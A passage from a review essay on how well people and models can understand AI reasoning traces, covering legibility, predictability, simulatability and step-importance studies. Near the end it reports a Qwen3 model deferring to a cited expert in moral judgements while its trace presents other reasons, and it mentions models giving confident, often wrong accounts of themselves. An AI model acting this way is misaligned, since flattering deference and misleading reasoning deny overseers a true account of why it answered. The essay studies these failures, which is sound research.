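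| Result | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median grade for describing the strategy (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| People who found the step where the model became confident (of 18) | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Median number of checking methods identified | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Median error in estimating the share of checking (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| People who reported redundant steps (of 18) | 15 | 14 | 14 |

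Participants who read the raw text typically described the strategy only in part, even though they were at a university, had no time limit, and were reading about fairly easy problems. The displays seem to have helped with the plan, but Felder and colleagues report no significant difference in the grades. The large improvement in estimating the share of checking means little, because both displays showed that share.

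On the other questions, the displays had no consistent advantage. Most people noticed redundant steps however they read the trace. The timeline did worse than raw text at helping people find the point of confidence, though the scoring may partly explain this. Four people using the displays chose a much earlier step, within the first attempt at a solution. One participant remarked that all three traces already contained the solution by then, which suggests a good grasp of the reasoning.

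All but one participant preferred a display to raw text, which one person compared to a book without chapters. The median usefulness rating was 8 out of 10 for the displays, significantly higher than the 4 for raw text. The displays may well have made reading more pleasant, as participants felt, but the gain in what they could show they had understood was smaller and less certain than the gain in ratings.

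### Weaker models as readers

Tests with people are slow, and Felder and colleagues could use only three traces. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, evaluated 84,396 traces with small language models as the readers. Their measure, transfer utility, is how much an unfinished trace helps a weaker model reach the right answer.

The procedure starts with a problem that the stronger model has solved. The weak model receives the problem with the first three sentences of the trace, then with the first six, and so on up to the full text. Each time, it continues the reasoning for up to 1,024 tokens and gives an answer, which is either right or wrong. Roytburg and colleagues divide every trace into 50 equal stretches, ending at 2%, 4% and so on up to 100%. Averaging over traces and over two weak models gives μ(x), the weak models' accuracy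 when they have seen x% of a trace. First-order transfer utility is the average of these values:

FOTU = [μ(2) + μ(4) + … + μ(100)] / 50

If the weak models always fail until the last stretch and then always succeed, the score is 1/50, or 0.02. If they always succeed once past the halfway point, it is 0.5.

A trace could score well by giving away the answer in its first line, so a second measure captures how evenly the help arrives. Let h(x) be the share of traces for which the weak model first succeeds at x%, leaving out traces where it never does. Second-order transfer utility is the entropy of this distribution, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

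SOTU = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log 50

It equals 1 when first successes are spread equally over all 50 stretches, and 0 when they all fall in the same one.

Roytburg and colleagues compared 12 reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission questions. They state in their abstract that the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility, but this is only partly true. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, and came 11th in first-order transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek R1, both among the four most accurate models at 70%, came first and third. Magistral-Small, whose accuracy was middling at 62%, came last. Across all 12 models, accuracy and first-order transfer utility had a fairly weak correlation of −0.39.

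Short traces are a likelier reason for the low scores. A strong model can skip steps that a weak model may be unable to fill in. GPT-OSS-120B and Magistral-Small both write relatively short traces, while the three top-ranked models write some of the longest. The correlation between length and transfer utility was 0.68. Length can't fully explain the scores, though, because the correlation between transfer utility and accuracy was still −0.37 after Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length. They also checked whether weak models were just copying answers that appeared early in the trace. The rankings stayed broadly similar when they left out the portions in which the answer had already appeared.

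DeepSeek R1 ranked third, although lay users gave its raw traces low ratings. In the lay ratings, R1's traces were compared with shorter texts, whereas Roytburg and colleagues compared them with other models' traces. Still, the ranking is consistent with Bhambri and colleagues' finding that small models benefit from training on reasoning that people find tedious.

A weak model is a poor substitute for a lay reader, partly because people can get bored and start to skim. A person also has to make sense of someone else's reasoning, while in this procedure the model receives the unfinished trace as the start of its own reply and only has to continue it. The score depends entirely on the final answer, which a reader can get right without understanding the plan.

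Weak models and people also need help with different things. When Bhambri and colleagues put the career questions directly to the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, which Roytburg and colleagues used as one of their weak readers, it got 7.48% right. People do well on the same dataset without reading a trace, so a good trace could greatly improve the small model's performance on such questions but has little room to improve theirs.

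Graduate-level science may be a closer match to the position of lay users. On mathematics problems, weak models were better at judging whether a trace was correct when it came from a model with high transfer utility. On the science questions, this link disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length. They suggest that checking those traces takes factual knowledge that small models lack, as most lay users would.

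Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test people and call for research on how transfer utility relates to real users' experience. Researchers could easily design a human version that stops a trace halfway and asks the reader to finish the problem.

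## Predictability: the next step or the next answer

Bhambri and colleagues measured predictability by asking readers whether they agreed that they "could anticipate the next steps or conclusions" from earlier parts of the reasoning. This rating is about the text they were reading. Most research on explanations uses "predictability" to mean how well a person can predict what a model will do with a new input, which is also called simulatability. Jalali and colleagues tested simulatability with their Boston apartments.

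The statement is also awkward to answer. Participants rated it after reading the whole trace, when a step that had surprised them might seem obvious. The form showed the model's answer above the reasoning, so nobody had to predict it. Readers of rule-built traces gave the highest rating, but they had little else to predict, because those traces contain two sentences and only the second is a next step.

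### Anticipating a robot

Research on robots has a more careful vocabulary for anticipating steps. Kambhampati, one of the three researchers behind the four ratings, had earlier helped to set it out in Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues' *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020). They imagine a manager watching an office robot that may be fetching coffee or mail. The robot's behavior is legible if it reveals the robot's goal. It is explicable if it fits what the manager expects of the robot. It is predictable if the manager, having seen the first few moves, can tell what the remaining ones will be. In symbols,

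predictability ∝ P(τ′ = τ | τ̂)

where τ̂ is the moves so far, τ′ is the continuation the observer expects, and τ is the continuation the robot has in mind. The more probability the observer gives to the true continuation, the more predictable the behavior.

A path can have some of these properties without others. A path that suits both coffee and mail is explicable, but does not reveal which one is the robot's goal. Another path in the example is highly predictable but neither explicable nor legible. The robot can't move up or revisit a square, so presumably an odd start can leave it few ways to continue, and the manager can foresee the next move without any idea of its purpose.

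Sreedharan and colleagues also tested how people interpret a detour. They told participants that the robot might have tasks other than coffee and mail, and put a plant and a bin in the picture. One group saw a roundabout path that had made the mail unreachable. In theory, this meant the robot's goal was coffee, yet 27 of 30 people concluded that it was neither coffee nor mail. In the group that saw a direct path, 28 of 31 correctly said coffee. People evidently took the detour as a sign that they didn't understand the robot, and readers may react similarly when a reasoning trace backtracks.

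Under these definitions, legibility and predictability require the observer to be right. Explicability requires only that the observer can think of some explanation for the behavior. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that explicable behavior can therefore reinforce a false belief about the robot. The questionnaire's predictability statement is closer to explicability, because nobody checked what readers had expected. A reader who expected the wrong next step but found the actual one reasonable could still rate the statement 5.

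### Two ways to test prediction

Most simulatability tests take one of the two forms that Doshi-Velez and Kim described. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, people were originally asked what change to the input would change the output. Researchers now usually alter the input themselves, which makes the test easier to run with many people. A person sees the original input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for the altered input.

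The question about Stine Bosse's employers can illustrate both. In a forward test, participants would first study several other career questions with the model's traces and answers. They would then see Bosse's list of facts without a trace and predict whether the model will answer Tryg, Alka or both. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

For a counterfactual test, participants would see the Bosse question with the model's trace and answer. The experimenter would then change one date, so that Bosse joined Tryg on 1 March 2006, the day after she left TDC, and the two jobs no longer overlapped. Participants would predict whether the model would still name Tryg. A trace that compares start and end dates suggests that it would not. In a harder version, Bosse would join Tryg on 28 February 2006, her last day at TDC. The prediction would then depend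 on whether this model counts one shared day as an overlap, and only a trace that states such a rule would help.

### Traces that separate the two meanings

Rule-built traces have next-step predictability without simulatability. After one example, a reader knows that the next trace will name a time relation and quote a fact. But if a model often missed overlaps of a single day, or treated as true the false entry that makes Bishop Thomas Wenski President of Vietnam, the template would have no place to show it.

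A short, rigid rule can be informative if the model follows it. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training models to behave as they describe themselves, gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but anyone who knows it can predict when the model will wrongly refuse or wrongly comply.

The raw trace about Gilbert Collard is the opposite case. A reader can hardly foresee each change of direction the model makes over his party membership, but those changes suggest what the answer depends on. A reader who has seen them might predict that the model would add the party membership if the question asked "which positions" instead of "which position".

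A trace can also state its answer in the first line. The rest is then easy to anticipate, since it has to support that answer, but the reader may be no better at predicting the model's answer to a new question. Such a trace would even look highly simulatable in a badly designed test. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) explains that many earlier tests asked for the model's output on the same input that the explanation was about, so the explanation could reveal the output.

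### Experiments with people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to prevent this. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some models classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and others classified people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for altered inputs, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

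Participants also couldn't do well just by knowing the true answer, because the model was wrong on half the cases. Before seeing explanations, they correctly predicted about 63% of the model's outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. Hase and Bansal tried five kinds of explanation, and only two clearly helped in any of the tests. LIME, one of the two tools in Jalali and colleagues' study, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points. A method that compares each case with a typical one raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. There were 39 completed tests across ten conditions, so smaller benefits could easily have gone undetected.

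Participants also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" This question is closer to the interpretability statement in the later questionnaire than to the predictability one. The ratings did not predict whether participants would correctly predict the model's answer in the altered case. For movie reviews, the estimated change in accuracy when a rating rose from 4 to 5 ranged from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 5.2. The range for incomes was similar, so a modest link remains possible.

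Chen and colleagues brought counterfactual tests to explanations in ordinary prose. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will infer that it would also say penguins can fly. The researchers had language models write follow-up questions of this kind, and hired annotators who had passed a qualifying exam to work out what each explanation implied. They then calculated the explanation's precision:

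precision = follow-ups where the inference matches the model's answer ÷ follow-ups where the explanation implies an answer

They also measured generality, which is higher when an explanation has implications for a more varied set of questions.

On yes–no questions that take several steps to answer, precision was 81% for GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning and 84% for explanations it wrote after answering. For the older GPT-3.5, both were about 77%. So when an explanation seemed to imply how the model would answer a related question, that inference was wrong about a fifth of the time. For example, GPT-4 wrote that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. Precision alone doesn't show how much an explanation helps, because the study had no comparison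 with people who saw only the original answer.

Readers' approval was again a poor guide to precision. Chen and colleagues asked people to judge how plausible the explanations were, based on their facts and logic. Among explanations of the same input, the correlation between plausibility and precision was within 0.02 of zero on one common measure and about 0.02 on another. Noise in the judgements probably doesn't fully explain this, since annotators' plausibility scores correlated with one another at nearly 0.4.

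In a more recent study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured confidence as well as accuracy. They asked 28 volunteers to predict how a "robot", in fact GPT-4, would answer follow-up questions. The volunteers first saw only the robot's answer to an initial question, and later also saw its explanation. Each time, they predicted yes or no, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasons.

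With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more right answers in 700. No group answered a second time without explanations, so some of the added confidence may have come from answering twice. But extra practice would not explain why confidence rose so much while accuracy hardly improved. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improve people's predictions. That is a generous reading, because the gain was small and uneven, with accuracy falling by two points on follow-ups written by GPT-3.5.

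The volunteers' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. For instance, after reading that some American pupils qualify for free or cheaper lunches, one volunteer inferred how the robot would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. People remained unsure when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. Details that sounded relevant misled some volunteers. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the robot would call police work dangerous.

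### Language models as predictors

Most recent studies use language models in place of people, because a model can make thousands of predictions cheaply. The largest is Mayne, Kang and colleagues' *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which covers 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model made yes–no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Five other models then predicted its judgement on a real case that differed from the first in at most two features. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

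normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or 35%. This normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. The conclusion also held when Mayne and colleagues replaced the explanations with the models' reasoning traces.

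Much of this gain does not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. When the predictors received an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain was only 1.7 to 4.3 points smaller, depending on the model family. Without explanations, predictors also expected too often that a changed input would change the answer, and explanations made this mistake much less common.

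Some explanations misled the predictors. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were followed by wrong predictions from all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving it into four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. The principle misled every predictor because it is clear and easy to apply.

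The form of an explanation matters too. In the later *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth gave three small models a passage and a question. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The models wrote some of the explanations themselves. For the others, the researchers altered parts of the passage to find which most influenced the answer, then put the results into a fixed template or had GPT-4o-mini write them up more fluently. The table shows the change in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

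| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Template quoting the most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Fluent rewrite of the influential evidence | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Template naming the most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

The sentence template always begins "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", so its form is as predictable as that of a rule-built trace. The template helped because a measurement of the model's behavior filled in the rest. Making the evidence easier to read removed most of the benefit.

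Step-by-step reasoning improved predictions the most, but much of the benefit came from information about the passage, which also helped people predict other models' answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by about 18. In one published example, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question is when that office was founded. The predictor can use that fact to anticipate the answer with little understanding of the model.

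These results come from tasks with short answers. Open-ended tasks are harder to score, because a reader can't predict the exact wording of the output, even from a good explanation. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) suggests asking whether an explanation narrows the possible outputs. If a model explains that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can expect its summary of a report on the Paris Olympics' opening ceremony to mention the ceremony.

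Explanations of unusual behavior and mistakes on open-ended prompts have done worse. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five models tried to predict how two Qwen models would respond to altered prompts. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations did not help. After training to explain themselves better, the Qwen models gave specific, confident and often wrong accounts of what would change their behavior. These new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which had presumably guessed better without them.

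Training models to write more predictive traces has also had limited success on general questions. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answers to related questions. They chose questions on which the two models disagreed, so that the second model had to rely on the trace. The second model's accuracy rose by about 2 points.

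It is unclear how far these results apply to human readers. Hong and Roth tested both volunteers and language models as predictors, and explanations raised the models' accuracy by roughly 15 to 30 points, compared with 2 for people. On the questions that both answered, model and human yes-or-no predictions matched only about 60% of the time. A trace can evidently contain information that a language model uses but a person overlooks.

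### When predictable steps are a merit

A high predictability rating is a merit in a text that people have to read through. A reader who knows where a trace is heading has less to keep in mind, and the raw traces, which were the least predictable, were also the most tiring. A regular order also helps with teaching, since someone learning to compare dates would do better with a trace that takes the same steps every time than with one where the method only emerges halfway through. It may also help with checking, because a reader who expects a step will notice if it is missing. But a reader who expects every step may stop reading them closely.

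The rating is much less useful to people deciding whether to rely on the model's next answer. They need a trace that includes the condition the answer depends on, and a model that keeps to that condition when the input changes. Editing a trace to make it flow can remove the information they need. For example, an editor would be quick to cut the hesitation over Collard's party membership, which is the best clue to how the model might answer a slightly different question.

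## Interpretability: believing that one knows why the model answered

For the interpretability rating, Bhambri and colleagues asked readers whether the reasoning helped them see why the model had reached its conclusion. "Why" can mean why the answer is right, which depends on the dates and facts, or why the model gave it, which depends on what happened inside the model. If a pupil copies an answer from a classmate and then writes out valid working, a teacher can follow every line and see why the answer is correct, but still be mistaken about why the pupil wrote it down.

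Readers can rate comprehensibility from their own experience of the text. The interpretability statement is about the model, and nobody can tell just by reading which parts of a trace affected the answer. Readers can only report a sense of having understood why the model answered as it did, and this sense was strongest for the rule-built traces.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four ways of explaining a machine-learning model and tested people on both what each explanation stated and what it left unspecified. People who understood what an explanation stated found it easy, even when they did badly on questions about what it left unspecified. Readers of a trace may likewise feel well informed about the model when they have understood only what the trace states.

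### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists call a similar mistake the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one can explain how something works in more depth than one really can. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

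People gave themselves lower ratings once they had tried to explain. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises several suggested reasons. One is that people who can name the main parts of a device tend to assume they know how the whole thing works. Another is that it is hard to say what a complete causal explanation would contain, whereas anyone can tell whether they have named a country's capital. Both reasons could apply to reasoning traces. A reader can easily name the parts of a trace, such as restating the question, comparing dates and checking the result, but has no way of telling how much is missing.

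Part of the illusion may come from the wording of the question. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, point out that the original instructions only asked people how well they felt they understood each device. People could have been thinking of what a zipper does when they first rated themselves, and of how its parts move when they rated themselves again. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this with 83 undergraduates, who rated their understanding of 15 devices and then explained a zipper and a manual air pump. Some rated their general understanding, while others rated how well they understood the physical workings. Ratings fell much less after the explanations in the second group, and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz report that the illusion disappeared for the air pump.

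Everyday language has the same ambiguity. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker. That person wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. When a question has an easy reading and a hard one, people may answer the easy one without noticing.

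The interpretability statement can also be read in a way that is easy to agree with. Readers of the question about Stine Bosse's employers could agree that they saw why the model answered Tryg, meaning only that the dates of the two jobs overlap. Someone who gave a 5 for that reason was rating the case for the answer rather than their knowledge of the model, so they were under no illusion. A more specific statement, such as "I know which steps the model's answer depended on", would probably have received lower ratings.

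### Lay users and a loan model

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion among people using an AI system. They recruited 40 people through a university mailing list and 107 through Prolific. The first group took part by video call with a moderator, and the second worked alone. Most participants said they had no practical knowledge of AI. They acted as private lenders, and a model predicted the risk that each applicant would miss a payment. The model was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees.

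The explanations came from SHAP, which calculates how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Participants saw a table of 16 applicants in which red cells marked features that raised the predicted risk and blue cells marked features that lowered it. For instance, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32%. Participants could sort the table, view other applicants, and invent an applicant to see what the model would predict.

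Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. The researchers told them that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant also understanding the effects of particular values and how they interact. The table shows the average ratings.

| Participants had just | Moderated group (40) | Online group (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Studied predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
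| Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Written their own account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicted the model's output for new applicants | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seen how many predictions they got right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The prediction test had eight questions. In six, participants chose the predicted risk of a new applicant from five ranges, and in the other two they chose which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. The moderated group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing, so participants had learned something about the model, but not much.

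Chromik and colleagues conclude that the illusion applies to explanations of this kind, but their results only partly match the original experiment. Writing an account of the model lowered ratings significantly in the moderated group but not online, where people spent less time on it. Taking the test did not lower ratings significantly in either group. Online, ratings fell most after people saw their results, and anyone who learns that they got three out of eight is likely to lower their rating. Still, the online group ended less confident than it had been before seeing any explanations, which suggests that its earlier ratings reflected little real knowledge of the model.

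The readers of reasoning traces gave their ratings under conditions most like those in the second row of the table, because they had just seen an explanation and had not been asked to put it in their own words or use it. If they resembled the loan participants, their ratings were near their highest point.

Ratings can also miss real understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites a study in which revealing a model's inner workings improved people's scores on tests of understanding but did not significantly affect how well they felt they understood it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they believe it comes from an authority. Bhambri and colleagues' instructions could have encouraged that belief by presenting every text as the model's own reasoning.

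### Deleting a sentence to see what changes

Researchers can measure the effects of a loan model's few features, and they can do the same for the sentences in a reasoning trace. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) measured how one sentence affects another, then tested whether people could identify those effects by reading. They call the connections that readers see between sentences the "narrative" and the computation that produces the text the model's "process".

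The measurement starts with a finished trace divided into sentences. The researchers choose a target sentence, delete one earlier sentence, and leave everything else before the target as it was. The model then continues from that point, and its new sentence is compared with the original target. If the meaning has changed, the deleted sentence influenced the target. In symbols, let q be the question, X the part of the trace before the target T, C a sentence in X, and M(q, X) the next sentence that the model writes. Then

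C → T if and only if M(q, X) ≉ M(q, X without C)

where ≉ means "does not have the same meaning as". At least one sentence must stand between C and T. If the deleted sentence came immediately before the target, the model would simply write the deleted sentence again.

Levy and colleagues set the models to always choose the most likely next token, so chance could not alter the new sentence. A separate language model rated how similar the two sentences were in meaning and in their role in the solution. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or lower out of 10 as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and left out those in between. They checked 200 of the ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

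The traces came from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on 15 school-level arithmetic problems that both models solved every time. Levy and colleagues made 50 multiple-choice questions from these traces. Each question showed the trace up to the target, with four earlier sentences marked as options. Only one of the four would change the target if deleted, and participants had to pick it. As a hint, they saw how the new target sentence would begin.

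Eighty people took the test on Prolific. All were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and 68 were already familiar with reasoning text. They had about an hour and could earn a bonus for a high score. They averaged 29.0%, with scores ranging from 12% to 48%. Guessing would give 25%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and neither did frequent users of AI. Spending longer on a question didn't help. Participants' ratings of how well they expected to do had no significant relationship with their scores.

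Participants often agreed on a wrong answer. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half chose the same option, and that option was correct for only about 40% of them. So agreement among readers is weak evidence that they have read a trace correctly, which is a problem for any study that treats consistent ratings as a sign of accuracy.

The average score is barely above chance, but that doesn't describe either model's result well. Participants got 37.8% right on text from R1, well above chance, and 20.9% on text from Qwen3, below chance. The below-chance score suggests that ordinary reading habits drew people towards the wrong sentence. With only about 25 questions for each model, a few unusual questions could account for much of the gap between the models.

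### The sprint question

One question shows what the test required. James runs three sprints of 60 metres three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total, which is 540 metres. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options are:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
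- D: a proposal to understand the components first

The correct option is C. Without C, the model's next sentence begins "So first, maybe I should find". Option B is tempting because it contains the figure in the target, but the problem also contains that figure, so the model can still use it without B.

It seems odd to count this against the reader. Deleting C made the model start on a plan instead of restating a fact, and either sentence could lead to 3 × 3 × 60. A good explanation of why the model answered 540 would not need to mention C. Levy and colleagues had the model rewrite only the target sentence, so their results don't show whether any deletion would change the final answer. On problems this easy, most probably wouldn't.

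Other published questions support the objection. In one, Carla's computer restarts in the middle of a download, and the influential sentence proposes breaking the problem into parts. When the researchers deleted it, the model wrote "Let me break it down step by step", which is nearly the same proposal. The target changed because the model had put the proposal back. To avoid this, Levy and colleagues had ruled out deleting the sentence just before the target, but evidently it can also happen with sentences further back.

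Always taking the most likely token is also a problem, because it removes chance without showing how close the decision was. If a model is almost equally likely to restate a fact or announce a plan, nearly any small edit could switch it from one to the other. The deleted sentence would then pass the test for influence even if it had little to do with the reasoning, and readers couldn't be expected to identify it.

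Levy and colleagues argue that passing the test is necessary for understanding the model's process. Someone who is wrong about which steps influenced later ones, they say, can't tell what strategy the model followed, which information it treated as relevant, or how it got from premises to conclusion, and anything else that person infers about the model will rest on a mistaken picture. They also consider the test lenient, because participants had to find only one influence and the wrong options were not designed to mislead. The hint also helped. On four of the eight questions published in the appendix, the majority chose the right answer, and in all four the hint returns to the subject of the deleted sentence, so people could have matched the two without thinking about influence.

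Some questions do suit this argument. In one about sheep, Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. The target multiplies 20 by 4 to get Charleston's total. Most people chose the sentence that relates Charleston to Seattle, but the sentence that mattered was "Seattle has 20 sheep". Without it, the model began to talk about working out Charleston's number and did not yet use the 20. The trace had also mentioned the 20 sheep earlier, but after the marked sentences, just before the target, it restated only the relation between Charleston and Seattle. A careful reader might have noticed this, so the question is a reasonable test of whether people can see what a step contributes.

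A question about the price of 16 glasses is harder to judge. The target sentence is "Wait, is that right?", which the model wrote after reaching the correct total of $64. The influential sentence is the first one, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model skipped the check and stated the cost. Whether a model checks its work is part of how it reaches an answer, though readers naturally treat phrases like "Okay, let's see" as filler. Levy and colleagues take results like this as a sign that models use language by different rules from people. The model could equally have been close to skipping the check already, so that a trivial edit was enough to change what it did.

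The condition is convincing if it concerns the steps on which the answer depends, because a reader surely has to know those to know why the model answered. It is less convincing if it extends to every sentence that can alter the wording of another. The experiment gives good evidence that people cannot see how sentences in a trace influence one another, but much weaker evidence that they misjudge what led to the answer.

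### Steps that make the answer more likely

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's effect on the final answer instead of on the next sentence. They stop a trace just before a step, let the model finish many times from there, and record how often it ends with a particular answer. They then do the same from just after the step. The importance of the step is the difference, which researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) call its advantage:

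A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the question and the trace so far, and a is the next step. A completed trace gets a reward of 1 if it ends in the chosen answer and 0 otherwise. V(s) is the expected reward before the step, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward after it. If 26 of 50 continuations that start before the step reach the chosen answer, and 47 of 50 that start after it do, the estimated advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

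Those figures match an example in the paper. A model's reasoning on a geometry problem contains two doubts that begin "Alternatively, maybe", and their wording doesn't show which one matters. The first concerns the setup of the problem and has no effect on the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. The second concerns the coordinates of one point and exposes a wrong sign, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%.

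The chosen answer can be the correct one or the one the original trace reached. Du and colleagues mostly use the latter, because they want to explain what the model did, including when it was wrong. Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate, so they also pool results from neighbouring steps. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 0.1.

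Du and colleagues drew their main data from small Qwen3 models solving six collections of mathematics problems, ranging from school arithmetic to competition level. The models mostly ran with their long "thinking" mode off, so the traces were shorter than R1's but still had dozens of steps. Consequential steps were rare, at about 2% of the steps in the traces used to test judges and about 0.5% with thinking mode on.

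A model may need a step that scores low. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. Working out one part of it may be logically necessary, but the model was going to do so anyway, so writing it down does not change the likely answer and the step's advantage is zero. By this measure, many of the arithmetic traces that Levy and colleagues used may have had no consequential steps, since the models always solved the problems. A reader might therefore look for a step that explains the answer when there is none.

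### Models as judges of importance

Du and colleagues then tested whether language models, rather than people, could pick out the consequential steps from the text. Four Qwen models of different sizes received the question, the correct answer, the full trace and one step at a time, and estimated how much each step had changed the probability of the trace's final answer.

The researchers scored the judges on how well they ranked consequential steps above the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.02, and even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.6 because the measurements are noisy. The best judge scored 0.065 on the main test set and 0.080 on competition problems excluded from the training data. It found only a small part of the information about importance in the text.

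Du and colleagues improved the same four models by fine-tuning them on traces with measured steps. The resulting "critics" scored 0.28 to 0.30 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces that ended in a right one. Among the steps that the critics ranked in the top 0.5%, 55–60% were consequential in traces with wrong answers, compared with only 8–16% in traces with right answers.

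Du and colleagues offer several explanations. A wrong trace often ends with a consequential step in which the model states an answer that its working did not lead to, and a critic can learn to flag that step without understanding the rest. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to notice than the idea that made a solution work. A third possibility is that the text of a correct solution contains little information about which step was decisive, which would explain why larger critics did hardly any better than small ones.

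Including the correct answer in the prompt may also have helped. A critic that knows the answer can look for where a wrong trace went wrong, but the answer offers no such clue when the trace is right. When Du and colleagues measured a step's importance by its effect on the chance of a correct answer, scores fell, and the critics no longer did relatively better on wrong traces. Their advantage on wrong traces therefore depends partly on how one defines importance.

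Lay readers have neither the correct answer nor any training on measured traces. They might still notice things that a model overlooks, and Du and colleagues' results can't rule that out. But the results from models, which don't rely on deleted sentences, point to the same conclusion as Levy and colleagues' test with people.

Another experiment shows how much a trace can mislead readers about why a model gave its answer. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 model, with thinking mode on, 100 stories from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose stories whose authors were, commenters strongly agreed, in the wrong. The model sided with the author in 37% of the stories, and in 95% when the prompt also mentioned an expert who thought the author was not in the wrong.

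Without the expert, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with only 15% with the expert, although the average length fell only from 19 steps to about 16. In the published example, the model discusses the author's intentions, the friend's advice and the other person's feelings before it mentions the expert's view and agrees with it. A reader could easily conclude that this discussion determined the answer, but the model was almost certain to give that answer before it wrote the first step.

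## Faithfulness: agreement with the facts or with the model's process

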